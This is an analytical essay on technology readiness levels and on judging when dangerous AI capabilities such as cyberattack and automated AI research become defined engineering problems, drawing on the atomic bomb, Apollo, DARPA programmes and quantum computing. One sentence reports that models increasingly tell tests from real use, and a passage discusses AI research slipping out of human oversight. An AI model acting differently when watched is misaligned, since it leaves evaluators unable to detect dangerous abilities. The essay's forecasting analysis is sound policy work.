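# Technology Readiness Levels and the Point Where Dangerous AI Capabilities Become an Engineering Problem

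## The question and the background it needs

Planning for dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) means preparing safeguards, laws and emergency procedures before AI systems gain the abilities that make them necessary. Most of that preparation takes months or years. For example, a legislature has to draft and pass a statute, and a hospital group has to replace software too old to patch. Planners therefore want to know how far off a given ability is, and especially when it will stop depending on a discovery that nobody can schedule. After that point, developing the ability is a *defined engineering problem*, meaning that researchers know the remaining sub-problems and can work through them with money and staff. The warning time may then shrink to the time that work takes.

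Space and defense agencies use technology readiness levels (TRLs) to score how fully engineers have demonstrated a technology, from 1 for basic principles to 9 for proven use. NASA staff began to develop the scale in 1974. It is the best-known measure of technical maturity, though they designed it for spacecraft.

People close to AI research misjudge the timing too. On January 14, 2026, a researcher now at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, made forecasts for the year. The researcher wrote in *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026) that the software engineering forecasts looked much too conservative within weeks. In June, the heads of the US, UK, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand cyber security agencies warned that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date "in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five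 Eyes* (2026).

Events that spring and summer moved at about that speed. In April the AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find security holes in software and work out how to exploit them, and said it was too dangerous to release. The programmer Willison (2026) recounts in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version that blocked security work, in June, that the US government put it under export controls that amounted to a ban three days later, and that users got it back on July 1.

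Holding a model back helps only for a limited time, because other developers catch up and some let anyone download their models. The UK's state testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), found that two downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Few legislatures can pass a law in that time. But acting early is also risky. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too soon may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

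### Frontier models and how developers build them

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, where "general-purpose" means that the same model can translate a letter, write a program and answer a chemistry question. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon are examples from late 2026. Each is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights automatically, adjusting them each time the model makes a mistake.

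That way of building makes planning harder. An aircraft designer decides what a part is for before making it, whereas an AI developer chooses the data, the network size and the training objective, then finds out much of what the model can do after training. New capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, as Bengio and colleagues note, and researchers still understand little about how the models work internally.

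Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text and other material and learns to predict what comes next. A run takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Developers track its progress with the *pretraining loss*. If the model gave probability *p* to the piece of text that came next, its loss on that piece is −log *p*, and the pretraining loss is the average over a large body of text. A lower loss means better predictions. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss measures how well a raw model can compress the information in text, and that researchers can use it to forecast a model's strength after pretraining.

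The second stage, post-training, makes the raw model useful. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on post-training, yet post-training is where models learn to solve science problems and write code. A forecast based on loss alone therefore misses much of the skill that matters for hacking or AI research.

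Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, a large part of which goes to computing power, or *compute*. Compute also matters after training, because many models now work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer, and they do better on hard problems when they can spend more compute on those steps. A test score therefore depends on the compute budget as well as the model, and a tester with a small budget can miss an ability that an attacker with a larger one would find. Developers who follow the leaders can avoid much of the original expense through *distillation*, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one.

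### Agents and capability evaluations

An *AI agent* is a model with tools and a goal. Developers add software that lets the model plan, run programs, browse the web, keep notes and try again when something fails, with little human help. Willison gave an agent access to five microphones in a room full of boxes, and it located the source of a beep to within about 40 centimeters. Agents matter for safety planning because they can carry out the steps of a cyberattack instead of only describing them to a person who would have to do the work.

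A *capability evaluation* is a structured test of what a model or agent can do. The best-known measure from such tests is METR's *time horizon*. METR records how long people take to complete a set of software tasks, then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to complete tasks that it solves half the time. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about five hours.

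Time horizons are easy to misread because equal steps on the chart can represent very unequal gains in ability. METR's method assumed that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs. The statistician Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for the AIs. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

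Good test results also tend to overstate practical usefulness. Some models were trained on the test questions, and test tasks are usually narrower and tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's in-house figure and 41 times Google's. The comparison is rough, since office work is messier than a benchmark and staff choose which tasks to give the AI, but those differences are unlikely to explain a factor of 33. Tests can also understate what a model can do. According to Bengio and colleagues, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so evaluators could miss a dangerous ability altogether.

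### Dangerous capabilities

A *dangerous capability* is something an AI system can do that could enable severe harm. It is usually the harmful side of a useful skill. For example, a system that writes working code can also help write malware. Several developers have committed to strengthening safeguards or halting if their systems reach stated levels of these capabilities, known as capability thresholds. Dangerous capabilities can be as different as cyberattack and automated AI research.

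To attack a computer network, someone has to find a weakness, write a program that exploits it, and move from the first machine to the ones that matter, usually without setting off alarms. Skilled people already do this. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers AI unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their work (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). Defenders can use the same skill to find and fix weaknesses first, so the balance of harm depends partly on who gets it and when.

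In automated AI research, AI systems build new AI systems by proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and judging the results. Each generation of models could speed up the making of the next, leaving less time for every other preparation, and people could lose the ability to oversee the process. These dangers exist even if no experiment hurts anyone. Kaplan writes that, given the uncertainties about alignment (whether models reliably do what people intend), "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

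Developers are nonetheless working toward the capability on purpose. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

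Outsiders can see one of these two capabilities more easily than the other. A government institute can build a practice network and test a released model on it, but evidence about automated research is mostly held by the companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR's staff could publish their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative.

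### What AI systems can do as of December 2026

In Willison's experience, frontier agents can now build most software that a user can clearly describe. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents at OpenAI finish, without human intervention, 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures were 23% and 13%, though changes in what staff delegate may account for some of the rise. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two models have solved AISI's hardest hacking test, in which the testers had planted no flaw for them to find. Models' judgment lags behind these abilities. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time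 Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Four questions that people confuse

A headline that an AI "can" do something may mean that the thing is possible, that someone knows how to achieve it, that someone has demonstrated it, or that someone is using it.

Engineers know how to build an airliner that flies from London to New York in under four hours, and Concorde made the trip that fast for decades. But no traveler can buy a ticket for such a flight now, because the airlines retired Concorde in 2003 and nothing has replaced it. Someone planning a trip needs to know whether the flight is available, not only whether it is possible.

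The difference between possible and path known is harder to see and matters most for warning time. Levin and Maas illustrate it with the atomic bomb in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, a 2020 workshop paper on human-level AI. The physics that permits a bomb was the same in 1932 as in 1942. Yet in 1932, they argue, the US government could have spent 40% of national income on the military uses of nuclear physics and probably still have had no bomb by 1935. Nobody had yet broken the problem into parts that engineers could work on, such as isotope separation and explosive lenses. By 1942 scientists had done so, three years before anyone demonstrated a weapon. Levin and Maas call this a *runway*, a period in which a massively funded engineering project could reach the goal within a few years. It begins as the problem gains *surface area*, their term for the extent to which many people can work on its parts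 at once.

Much of the public evidence about AI concerns demonstration or use, but people read it as evidence about the path. The result on AISI's hacking test is a demonstration. The Rundown AI also reports Anthropic's estimate that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, which is evidence about use. Neither is enough to establish whether fully automating AI research still requires an idea that nobody has had. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which suggests that its leaders think the remaining work can be scheduled. This is weak evidence, because companies also set dates that they only hope to meet.

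With aircraft or bombs, engineers generally know the path before they have anything to demonstrate. In AI development, a demonstration can be the first evidence that a path exists. For example, a developer may train a larger model for general reasons and discover in testing that it can break into networks.

A TRL score has a similar limit because assessors base it mainly on what engineers have already demonstrated and, at the top of the scale, on use. At TRL 4, the components of a technology work in a laboratory, but the score doesn't show whether the engineers know everything that remains to be done or are missing an idea they need to reach TRL 5.

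## What makes a hard problem a defined engineering problem

A planner needs some way to recognize when engineers already have the ideas they need to solve a problem and only have to do the work. Levin and Maas tried to describe that point in a 2020 paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI at least as capable as people in every kind of thinking. The core of their argument applies to any hard technical goal.

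### Levin and Maas's argument

The argument starts from the fact that problems differ in surface area, meaning how many people can usefully work on them at once. Some research needs a sequence of theoretical breakthroughs, each depending on the one before, and only a few people in the world may be able to make them. A government that hired a thousand more researchers would have no useful work for them. Those researchers could contribute if the problem could be divided into parts for separate teams to work on at the same time.

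Levin and Maas place AGI on a scale that begins before Alan Turing published "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" in 1950. Nobody had yet formulated the problem, so money was almost irrelevant. At the other end, scientists have answered every question, and someone only has to build a piece of hardware, feed in data or reassign enough existing computers. In between, a discovery tends to enlarge the problem's surface area, creating work for more people because they then know what to try to build.

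Past some point on that scale, more resources speed up the work, and the runway begins. Levin and Maas use "massively funded project" to mean one about as large as the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon program each took about 0.4% of US gross domestic product at their peak, which would have been around $80 billion a year when Levin and Maas wrote. They have in mind a project that shortens more than a decade of work to about three and a half years, as with the bomb, or at most eight, as with Apollo. Their assumption that only a few rich states could pay for this now looks outdated, since Microsoft alone announced plans in January 2025 to spend about $80 billion on AI data centers in one fiscal year.

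Levin and Maas conclude that a government that believes no budget could get it to AGI soon has little reason to race and is freer to cooperate with others on safety. Once it sees a workable roadmap, it may reason that its rivals can sprint too, and start at once even if it is unsure that the science is ready. Levin and Maas compare this to a one-off prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. Decades of slow research can therefore still lead to an abrupt change in policy. They suggest six classes of signal that might show a runway is near.

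Money also helps before the runway, because it pays for more people to look for the missing idea. That raises the odds of finding it in a given year, but can't determine which year that will be. Having a runway also doesn't mean that anyone will hurry. The Human Genome Project took 13 years at about $400 million a year in 2020 dollars. LIGO, the American detector of gravitational waves, took 19 years at less than $33 million a year. Levin and Maas think such projects were arguably comparable to the atomic bomb as engineering, but governments felt no urgency about them.

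### Three scenarios and the last discovery

In 2020, Levin and Maas thought the most likely scenario was that a runway to AGI would appear, but only after more basic research. For example, human thought may depend on some elementary operation that people have not yet discovered.

The second possibility is that the breakthroughs have already happened and few people have noticed. Larger networks, more data and more computing power would then be enough. Some technical challenges would remain, but many well-paid computer scientists "could be confidently expected to eventually solve" them.

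In the third scenario, there is never a runway. Researchers keep building better systems without a roadmap until someone makes a single discovery, perhaps in mathematics or neuroscience, that takes almost no resources to apply and turns existing systems into AGI.

The third scenario is a serious objection to watching for a runway, because the warning time would be close to zero and nobody could rule the scenario out beforehand. Levin and Maas answer that this scenario would be surprising, because the closest precedents they can find, from the atomic bomb to the Large Hadron Collider, all took large-scale engineering. Their answer is weaker than it looks, because they drew these precedents from a list of megaprojects, which would not include a goal that people reached through one cheap discovery.

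For decades, for example, doctors managed stomach ulcers with diets, antacids and surgery. In the early 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren found a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, that turned out to cause most of them, and doctors could then cure most patients with antibiotics that pharmacies already stocked. A huge engineering project to cure ulcers would never have made sense, because nobody knew what to build until the discovery, and very little needed building after it.

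It is hard to say how often this happens with goals as large as AGI. A big system usually has many parts, so it's less likely to be missing exactly one idea. But AI is closer to the ulcer case than a rocket is, since a developer can run a new algorithm on computers that are already running.

### The atomic bomb, 1932 to 1945

In 1932, the year in which Levin and Maas set their thought experiment, James Chadwick discovered the neutron, the particle that drives a nuclear chain reaction. Nobody yet knew that a uranium nucleus could split, and lack of money was not the obstacle. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons, almost certainly split it, and concluded that they had made new elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that same year that the nucleus might have broken apart, but hardly anyone followed it up. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann got the chemistry right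 in December 1938, though an ordinary laboratory could have made the discovery at any time in the previous four years.

After that, the sub-problems took shape quickly. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940), two refugee physicists in Britain, explained that a bomb would require processing a large amount of uranium to separate out its light isotope, U-235, which makes up about 0.7% of the natural metal. The available separation methods were slow, and nobody had yet applied them to uranium. Frisch and Peierls thought the difficulties "by no means insuperable", but had too little experience of large chemical plants to estimate the cost reliably.

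Experts who looked at the question a year later still disagreed. In July 1941, a report from the US National Academy of Sciences disappointed Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, his disappointment ended several days later, when he received a draft from the MAUD Committee, a British government group. The committee's members wrote that they had started "with more skepticism than belief" but had concluded that a uranium bomb was possible. They estimated that ten kilograms of U-235 would be enough and that a bomb could be ready in about two years, according to the US Department of Energy. The bomb took four years, partly because the US did not commit to full-scale construction until late 1942.

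Outsiders had much less evidence. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing papers on fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb.

Engineering then began before the science was finished. *Technical Review to August 1944*, a chapter in the official history of the Los Alamos laboratory, lists what the laboratory's physicists had not confirmed in April 1943. They had not measured how many neutrons a fission releases when a fast neutron causes it, and they did not know for certain that one fission would follow another quickly enough. Nobody had shown that plutonium, the other candidate explosive, released as many neutrons as uranium. The physicists thought it extremely unlikely that any of these uncertainties would lead to failure. In July 1943 they measured the neutrons from plutonium using a barely visible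 speck, and the result was favorable. By then the government had decided to build the plutonium reactors at Hanford.

The designers meant to build both bombs like guns, firing one piece of uranium or plutonium into another to make a mass large enough to explode. Measurements in the summer of 1944 brought a worse surprise, confirming that plutonium from a reactor contained too much plutonium-240, an isotope that gives off stray neutrons, so the two pieces would have melted before they came together. On July 17 Los Alamos stopped work on the plutonium gun. That left implosion, which meant surrounding a ball of plutonium with explosives and squeezing it from every side at once. The Department of Energy describes implosion at that time as "a long shot". The squeeze had to be symmetrical, but the first successful photographs of imploding cylinders showed jets of metal shooting ahead of the rest,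 though one suggestion was that the jets were optical illusions.

In August 1944, research and routine engineering were going on in the same laboratory. Staff had thoroughly tested a faster gun than the uranium bomb needed and met no new basic difficulties with it. On August 7, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, promised a uranium bomb by August 1, 1945. He promised implosion weapons in the second quarter of 1945 if the experiments went well. The US dropped the uranium bomb on August 6, 1945, without having tested the complete design. The implosion device exploded in New Mexico on July 16, 1945, about two weeks after the second quarter ended.

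One forecast was riskier than the other, though both turned out nearly right. According to the Department of Energy, plutonium had no place in wartime planning in late 1944 "unless a breakthrough in implosion technology could be found". Los Alamos recovered partly because it had kept working on implosion as a backup and could reorganize around it within weeks. Some basic quantities remained uncertain almost to the end. The department also reports that new calculations in the spring of 1945 raised the expected yield of the first weapon from 1,000 tons of TNT to about 5,000. The bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki yielded about 15,000 and 21,000 tons.

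### Apollo

When President Kennedy asked Congress on May 25, 1961 to fund a moon landing before the end of the decade, the US had 15 minutes of experience with human spaceflight. It also had Newton's mechanics, a missile industry and a very large rocket engine, the F-1, already in development. A month earlier, the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun had told the vice president that a landing would need a rocket with about ten times the performance of the Soviet ones, and that an all-out program could manage it in 1967 or 1968. The landing came in 1969. Von Braun wanted the program to go ahead, so his confidence alone was poor evidence, but other engineers could check the calculations behind it.

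Much was still unknown. NASA did not choose a route until July 1962, and that route required two spacecraft to meet in orbit around the moon. No crew managed such a meeting even in Earth orbit until December 1965. Some scientists feared that a lander would sink into deep dust, until Soviet and American robots landed safely in 1966.

The F-1 engine gave the most trouble. Its flame could start to oscillate violently enough to destroy the engine, and no one understood the theory well enough to design the fault out. So engineers set off small bombs inside running engines to provoke the oscillation, then altered the plate that sprays in the fuel until the disturbance died out in a fraction of a second. This took about 2,000 full-scale firings. They never fully understood the problem, but they had a test that clearly showed within seconds whether a design worked, and enough engines that they could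 afford to destroy some in testing.

### Strategic Computing and the campaign against cancer

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran its Strategic Computing Initiative from 1983 to 1993 at a cost of about $100 million a year. Its planners organized the work around three military demonstrations: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a battle-management system for the Navy. All three depended on advances in computer vision, speech recognition and expert systems (programs that apply rules written by people), which in turn depended on faster computers. Every part had a team, a budget and milestones, so on paper the problem had many separate parts that people could work on.

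But several items in DARPA's plan were only names for things that nobody knew how to do. In 1985 the vehicle followed a test road at walking pace. It later had trouble with shadows and mud, and DARPA abandoned it before the end of the decade. Levin and Maas judge that the agency "effectively misjudged that it was on the runway". They overstate its goal when they describe it as what people would now call AGI, since the three demonstrations were much narrower. If anything, the example is more worrying because DARPA misjudged even these narrower goals.

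Informed people doubted the plan, though DARPA's own experts had written it. In 1984 members of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility publicly argued that such systems would fail in situations their programmers had not foreseen. The same year, the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank warned colleagues that inflated expectations would cause funding to collapse. Much of what computer vision lacked turned out to be neural networks that learn from examples and computers fast enough to train large ones. Researchers had both by about 2012. Engineers in the 1980s could already forecast the growth of computing power fairly well, but hardly anyone knew that progress in computer vision depended on it.

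The American campaign against cancer had even less of a plan. In January 1971 President Nixon asked Congress for an extra $100 million and called for the kind of effort that had split the atom and reached the moon. The National Cancer Act followed in December, and the National Cancer Institute's budget roughly tripled within five years. Some supporters hoped for a cure by 1976, the country's 200th birthday.

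Cancer is well over a hundred diseases, and in 1971 nobody knew what made a cell turn cancerous. Many researchers suspected viruses. In 1976, a group led by J. Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus showed that a cancer-causing gene in a chicken virus had come from a normal gene in healthy cells.

The biologist Sol Spiegelman had compared an all-out effort against cancer at that stage to attempting a moon landing without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. The age-adjusted US death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third, largely because fewer people smoke.

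Researchers did make progress on some individual cancers. Doctors were already learning to cure childhood leukemia with combinations of drugs when Nixon spoke, and they could improve the combinations trial by trial. Chronic myeloid leukemia took longer. Researchers spotted its characteristic abnormal chromosome in 1960 and worked out in the 1980s that it produces an overactive enzyme. That gave chemists a target, and in 2001 US regulators approved imatinib, a drug that blocks the enzyme. The campaign was useful because its extra money helped pay for this kind of basic research, but it was a poor basis for promising a cure by a particular date.

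### The Quantum Benchmarking Initiative

DARPA is now making a more careful attempt to judge whether a problem is ready. Its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI) is meant to establish whether any company can, by 2033, build a quantum computer whose computing value exceeds its cost. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which obey the rules of quantum physics and allow some calculations that no ordinary computer could finish. Today's machines make too many errors for most practical uses.

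Altepeter (2024), the program's first manager, set out the method in *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI)*, a slide presentation for applicants. In Stage A, a company has six months and up to $1 million to describe a complete machine and a plausible way to build it. Stage B lasts a year and pays up to $15 million. The company presents its research plan, the plan's risks, and the prototypes that would show it had reduced them. In Stage C, worth up to $300 million, government teams test components and prototypes. DARPA considers a company that completes Stage C ready to begin final design and construction.

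The Stage A evaluators break each concept down into its physical components, how they function together, and the company's working processes. These branch into 16 topics and 50 criteria, some of which cover the interfaces between components. The evaluators deliberately ignore small improvements on current machines. Altepeter explained why with an analogy in an interview for Breaking Defense's *DARPA plans 'major expansion' of quantum computing push next month*. Ranking space programs by the highest altitude reached so far, he said, would put a swindler on a ladder above engineers testing a rocket motor on the ground.

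DARPA has become much more optimistic about quantum computing. At the program's launch in July 2024, Altepeter said, "Our opening position is skepticism," according to DARPA's *Moving Quantum Computing from Hype to Prototype* (2024). Slides from that September describe success by 2033 as unlikely. Early in 2025, Microsoft and PsiQuantum reached the final stage through a pilot program, which Altepeter told Breaking Defense was a surprise. By March 2026, the program's new head, Micah Stoutimore, thought success "now seems likely", according to DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative expands quest to separate hype from reality* (2026).

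*DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on October 7, 2026 DARPA moved four more companies into Stage C, each using a different type of qubit: Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ. Six companies are now in this final stage, seven are in Stage B and two are in Stage A. Nobody built a useful quantum computer during those two years, but the evaluators changed their minds because plans, components and prototypes gave them evidence of progress toward one. A single score for what engineers have demonstrated would largely leave out that evidence.

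DARPA's official forecast is that at least one company will more likely than not succeed by 2033, because the companies face different obstacles. Suppose each of the six companies in Stage C had only an 11% chance of success, and their outcomes were independent. The chance that all six would fail would be 0.89⁶, or about 50%, so the chance of at least one success would also be about 50%, even though each company would probably fail. The real companies share some obstacles, such as the need to correct errors on a large scale, so with the same individual odds, all six would be more likely to fail.

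The forecast could still be wrong. Atom Computing did not make it through the later rounds of the pilot, yet it reached the final stage about 20 months after Microsoft and PsiQuantum. Either its plan improved a lot or the earlier reviewers were too harsh. The decisive tests are also still to come. Edwards (2026), in *DARPA Adds 4 Companies to QBI's Final Stage*, notes that IonQ's agreement runs through 2029 and that IBM plans to deliver its first fault-tolerant machine that year. A fault-tolerant machine keeps working despite errors in its parts.

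### A working definition

The five cases suggest four conditions that a goal must meet to count as a defined engineering problem:

1. People can agree in advance on what would count as success.
2. The list of remaining sub-problems is complete enough that solving them all, including making the parts work together, would achieve the goal.
3. Each sub-problem has a method that has already made measurable progress on it, or several candidate methods that would fail for unrelated reasons.
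4. Tests give answers quickly enough for people to drop a failing method and try another within the schedule.

| Goal and date | Agreed success | Complete list | Methods | Fast tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1932 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Uranium bomb, August 1944 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plutonium bomb, August 1944 | Yes | Probably | No | Yes |
| Moon landing, 1961 | Yes | Nearly | Yes | Yes |
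| Strategic Computing, 1983 | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Cure for cancer, 1971 | No | No | For a few cancers | No |
| Useful quantum computer, October 2026 | Yes | Under test | Several rivals | Partly |

Hindsight makes the table look more certain than anyone could have been at the time, especially about whether a list was complete, because no one can prove that nothing is missing. The chemist Glenn Seaborg warned about plutonium-240 before measurements confirmed it, but Strategic Computing's planners had no comparable warning that computing power was their main shortage. Any judgment about the second condition can therefore only be probable, and it is most useful when it comes from people who can inspect the plan and have no financial stake in it.

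The definition is broader than Levin and Maas's runway because it includes neither a budget nor a deadline. A goal can be a defined engineering problem for decades if nobody pays for the work or if one step is slow. The knowledge also doesn't have to be public, as long as some group capable of doing the work has it. In 1942, the best evidence available to Flyorov that such a group existed was the absence of fission papers from the journals.

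### A gradual shift with a last step

For most goals, the change from a hard problem to a defined engineering problem is gradual, because different sub-problems become workable at different times. The Los Alamos history describes a "gradual shift" from nuclear physics through the assembly of the bomb to final development, with much overlap. But the goal as a whole can still become a defined engineering problem quite suddenly.

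Suppose that several routes lead to a goal, and let *t*ᵢⱼ be the date when sub-problem *j* on route *i* first has a workable method. A route becomes a defined engineering problem only when its slowest sub-problem does, and the goal becomes one as soon as any route does. The date for the goal is therefore

*T* = minᵢ maxⱼ *t*ᵢⱼ.

On the plutonium route, the reactor was workable by the end of 1942 and the chemistry by August 1944. Assembly came last, in about the spring of 1945. The uranium route was ready sooner, so a bomb of some kind was a defined engineering problem while the plutonium bomb was still a research project. In Levin and Maas's third scenario, the slowest sub-problem needs a discovery and every other part is already built, so almost no work remains after *T*.

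An average across sub-problems can therefore mislead a planner. Two goals may both be nine-tenths solved when one needs only tedious manufacturing work and the other still needs a new idea. A sub-problem that looks solved can also reopen, as assembly of the plutonium bomb did between early 1944 and August of that year. A change of approach can remove sub-problems as well as add them. Los Alamos chemists had spent more than a year learning to reduce the impurities in plutonium to a few parts per million, and had nearly succeeded, when the switch to implosion made most of that purity unnecessary.

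## How technology readiness levels are assigned

A TRL records the most realistic test a technology has passed, so it is a poor guide to how much work remains. But outsiders can check a test result more easily than an engineer's forecast for next year.

Stanley Sadin, a researcher at NASA, devised the first version of the scale in 1974, with seven levels. NASA did not formally define the levels until 1989, according to the *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. NASA's history of the scale (2023) includes a 1995 white paper by John Mankins, who set out the nine levels that agencies use today.

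In 1999 GAO reported that weapons programs ran a greater risk of delays and overspending when they used immature technology, and it recommended wider use of TRLs. The US Department of Defense (DoD) endorsed them in 2001 and produced its first handbook in 2003, according to DoD's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023). MITRE's *TMaF Quick Start Packet* (2026), a briefing on moving new technology into military use, links to a newer edition of the guidebook from February 2025.

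### The nine levels

The table condenses the hardware definitions in DoD's 2023 edition. A breadboard is a rough assembly of parts that works like the final system but need not look like it.

| TRL | What engineers have | Test setting | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic scientific principles | None | Published research that identifies the principles |
| 2 | An idea for an application | None | Publications that outline the application, with supporting analysis |
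| 3 | Separate parts that show the key function | Laboratory | Measurements compared with predictions |
| 4 | A breadboard of the basic parts working together | Laboratory | Test results, and an estimate of how the breadboard differs from the planned system |
| 5 | A more faithful breadboard with realistic supporting parts | Relevant environment | Test results, problems met, and differences between the test and real use |
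| 6 | A prototype close to the final performance, weight and volume | Relevant environment | As for TRL 5, plus plans for solving the problems |
| 7 | A prototype at or near the planned system | Operational environment | Results from, for example, an aircraft, a vehicle or space, plus plans for solving problems |
| 8 | The finished system | Expected conditions of use | Results across the range of conditions, and a judgment on whether the system will meet its requirements |
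| 9 | The finished system | Real missions | Reports from operational testing |

As the TRL rises, the tested item becomes more complete and the test more closely resembles real use, though not always both at the same step. Between TRL 5 and TRL 6, the breadboard becomes a prototype, but engineers still test it in a relevant environment. Between TRL 8 and TRL 9, the system stays the same and only the setting changes. DoD warns that the step from TRL 3 to TRL 4 may take a different amount of effort than the step from TRL 6 to TRL 7, so an average of several scores means very little.

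A *relevant environment* reproduces the most important and most stressful conditions of real use but can leave out the rest. Testers therefore have to know in advance which stresses matter, and they may be wrong. Tests in an operational environment, which begin at TRL 7, can reveal design problems that nobody anticipated.

Both kinds of test require more than one success under easy conditions. DoD expects engineers to test a technology across its full range of intended uses, or to test the important uses and extend the results with accepted methods of analysis. A harsh test isn't necessarily a relevant one. Engineers expose space hardware to vacuum, extreme temperatures and radiation to qualify it for flight, but DoD does not count this as the demonstration that TRL 6 requires, presumably because hardware can survive these conditions without showing that it does its job.

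Software has no weight or volume, so DoD defines separate levels for it. At TRL 5, developers try the software on realistic problems with simulated connections to existing systems. At TRL 6, the problems are full-scale and some of the connections are real. To reach TRL 7, the software has to perform acceptably with real users, heavy loads, security demands and imperfect communications.

### Scoring a new sensor

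Suppose engineers develop an infrared sensor to recognize vehicles from a fixed mast guarding a military base. The army later decides to use the same sensor to guide a missile. The sensor is imaginary, but its technology readiness levels for use in the missile follow DoD's guidance.

| Latest evidence | Score for the mast | Score for the missile |
|---|---|---|
| The detector's sensitivity matches predictions in the laboratory | 3 | 3 |
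| Detector, lens and processor work together on a bench | 4 | 4 |
| A realistic assembly recognizes vehicles from a tower | 5 | 4 |
| A near-final prototype does so in heat, dust and darkness | 6 | 4 |
| The finished sensor guards a real base | 9 | 4 |
| The sensor works while an aircraft carries it | 9 | 5 |
| The sensor works in flight on a substitute missile | 9 | 6 |

A tower can provide the right view and distance, which may be enough for TRL 5 if motion doesn't matter, but in a missile motion almost always matters. DoD therefore normally expects a *captive carry* test for TRL 5, in which an aircraft carries the sensor without releasing it, and a flight on a prototype or substitute missile for TRL 6. When the army changes its plans, the score falls from 9 to 4 even though the sensor is the same. The bench test still counts, but no one has shown that the parts work together while they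 shake and accelerate.

A TRL applies to a technology in a particular use. DoD's guidebook describes a real display that projects images into the wearer's eye. Vehicle commanders and helicopter pilots had tried prototypes, which was enough for TRL 6. To reach TRL 7, the military would have had to test the display with infantry soldiers, who carry their equipment on foot through bad weather and combat. Similarly, DoD might reassess a vehicle proven in the desert before sending it to a jungle.

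The fall from 9 to 4 is a poor guide to how hard it will be to get back to 9. The engineers may only need a stiffer mounting, or they may find that vibration ruins the image and that they have no way to correct it. After assigning a TRL, NASA's assessors separately estimate the "advancement degree of difficulty". According to GAO, that means working out what activities would raise the score, what they would cost, how long they would take and how likely they are to prove impossible. Not every agency makes this estimate. It is closer to what a planner needs, but outsiders can't check a forecast as easily as a test result.

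### The assessment, step by step

GAO's guide, which it worked on from 2013 to 2019 with more than 180 experts, divides an assessment into five steps. An agency plans the assessment and picks a team, identifies the critical technologies, scores them, reports the results and acts on them. DoD recommended the same steps in 2023.

The program manager drafts the assessment plan, which defines the TRLs and sets out how much evidence is required and how to handle disagreements. A typical team has three to five experts in the relevant fields who don't work on the program. Outside experts are used because optimism about a technology's readiness is common, especially among contractors still competing for the contract. But the program manager usually recruits the team and provides much of its evidence, so the team isn't fully independent. Where independent experts are scarce, GAO suggests having a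 separate board review the team's work.

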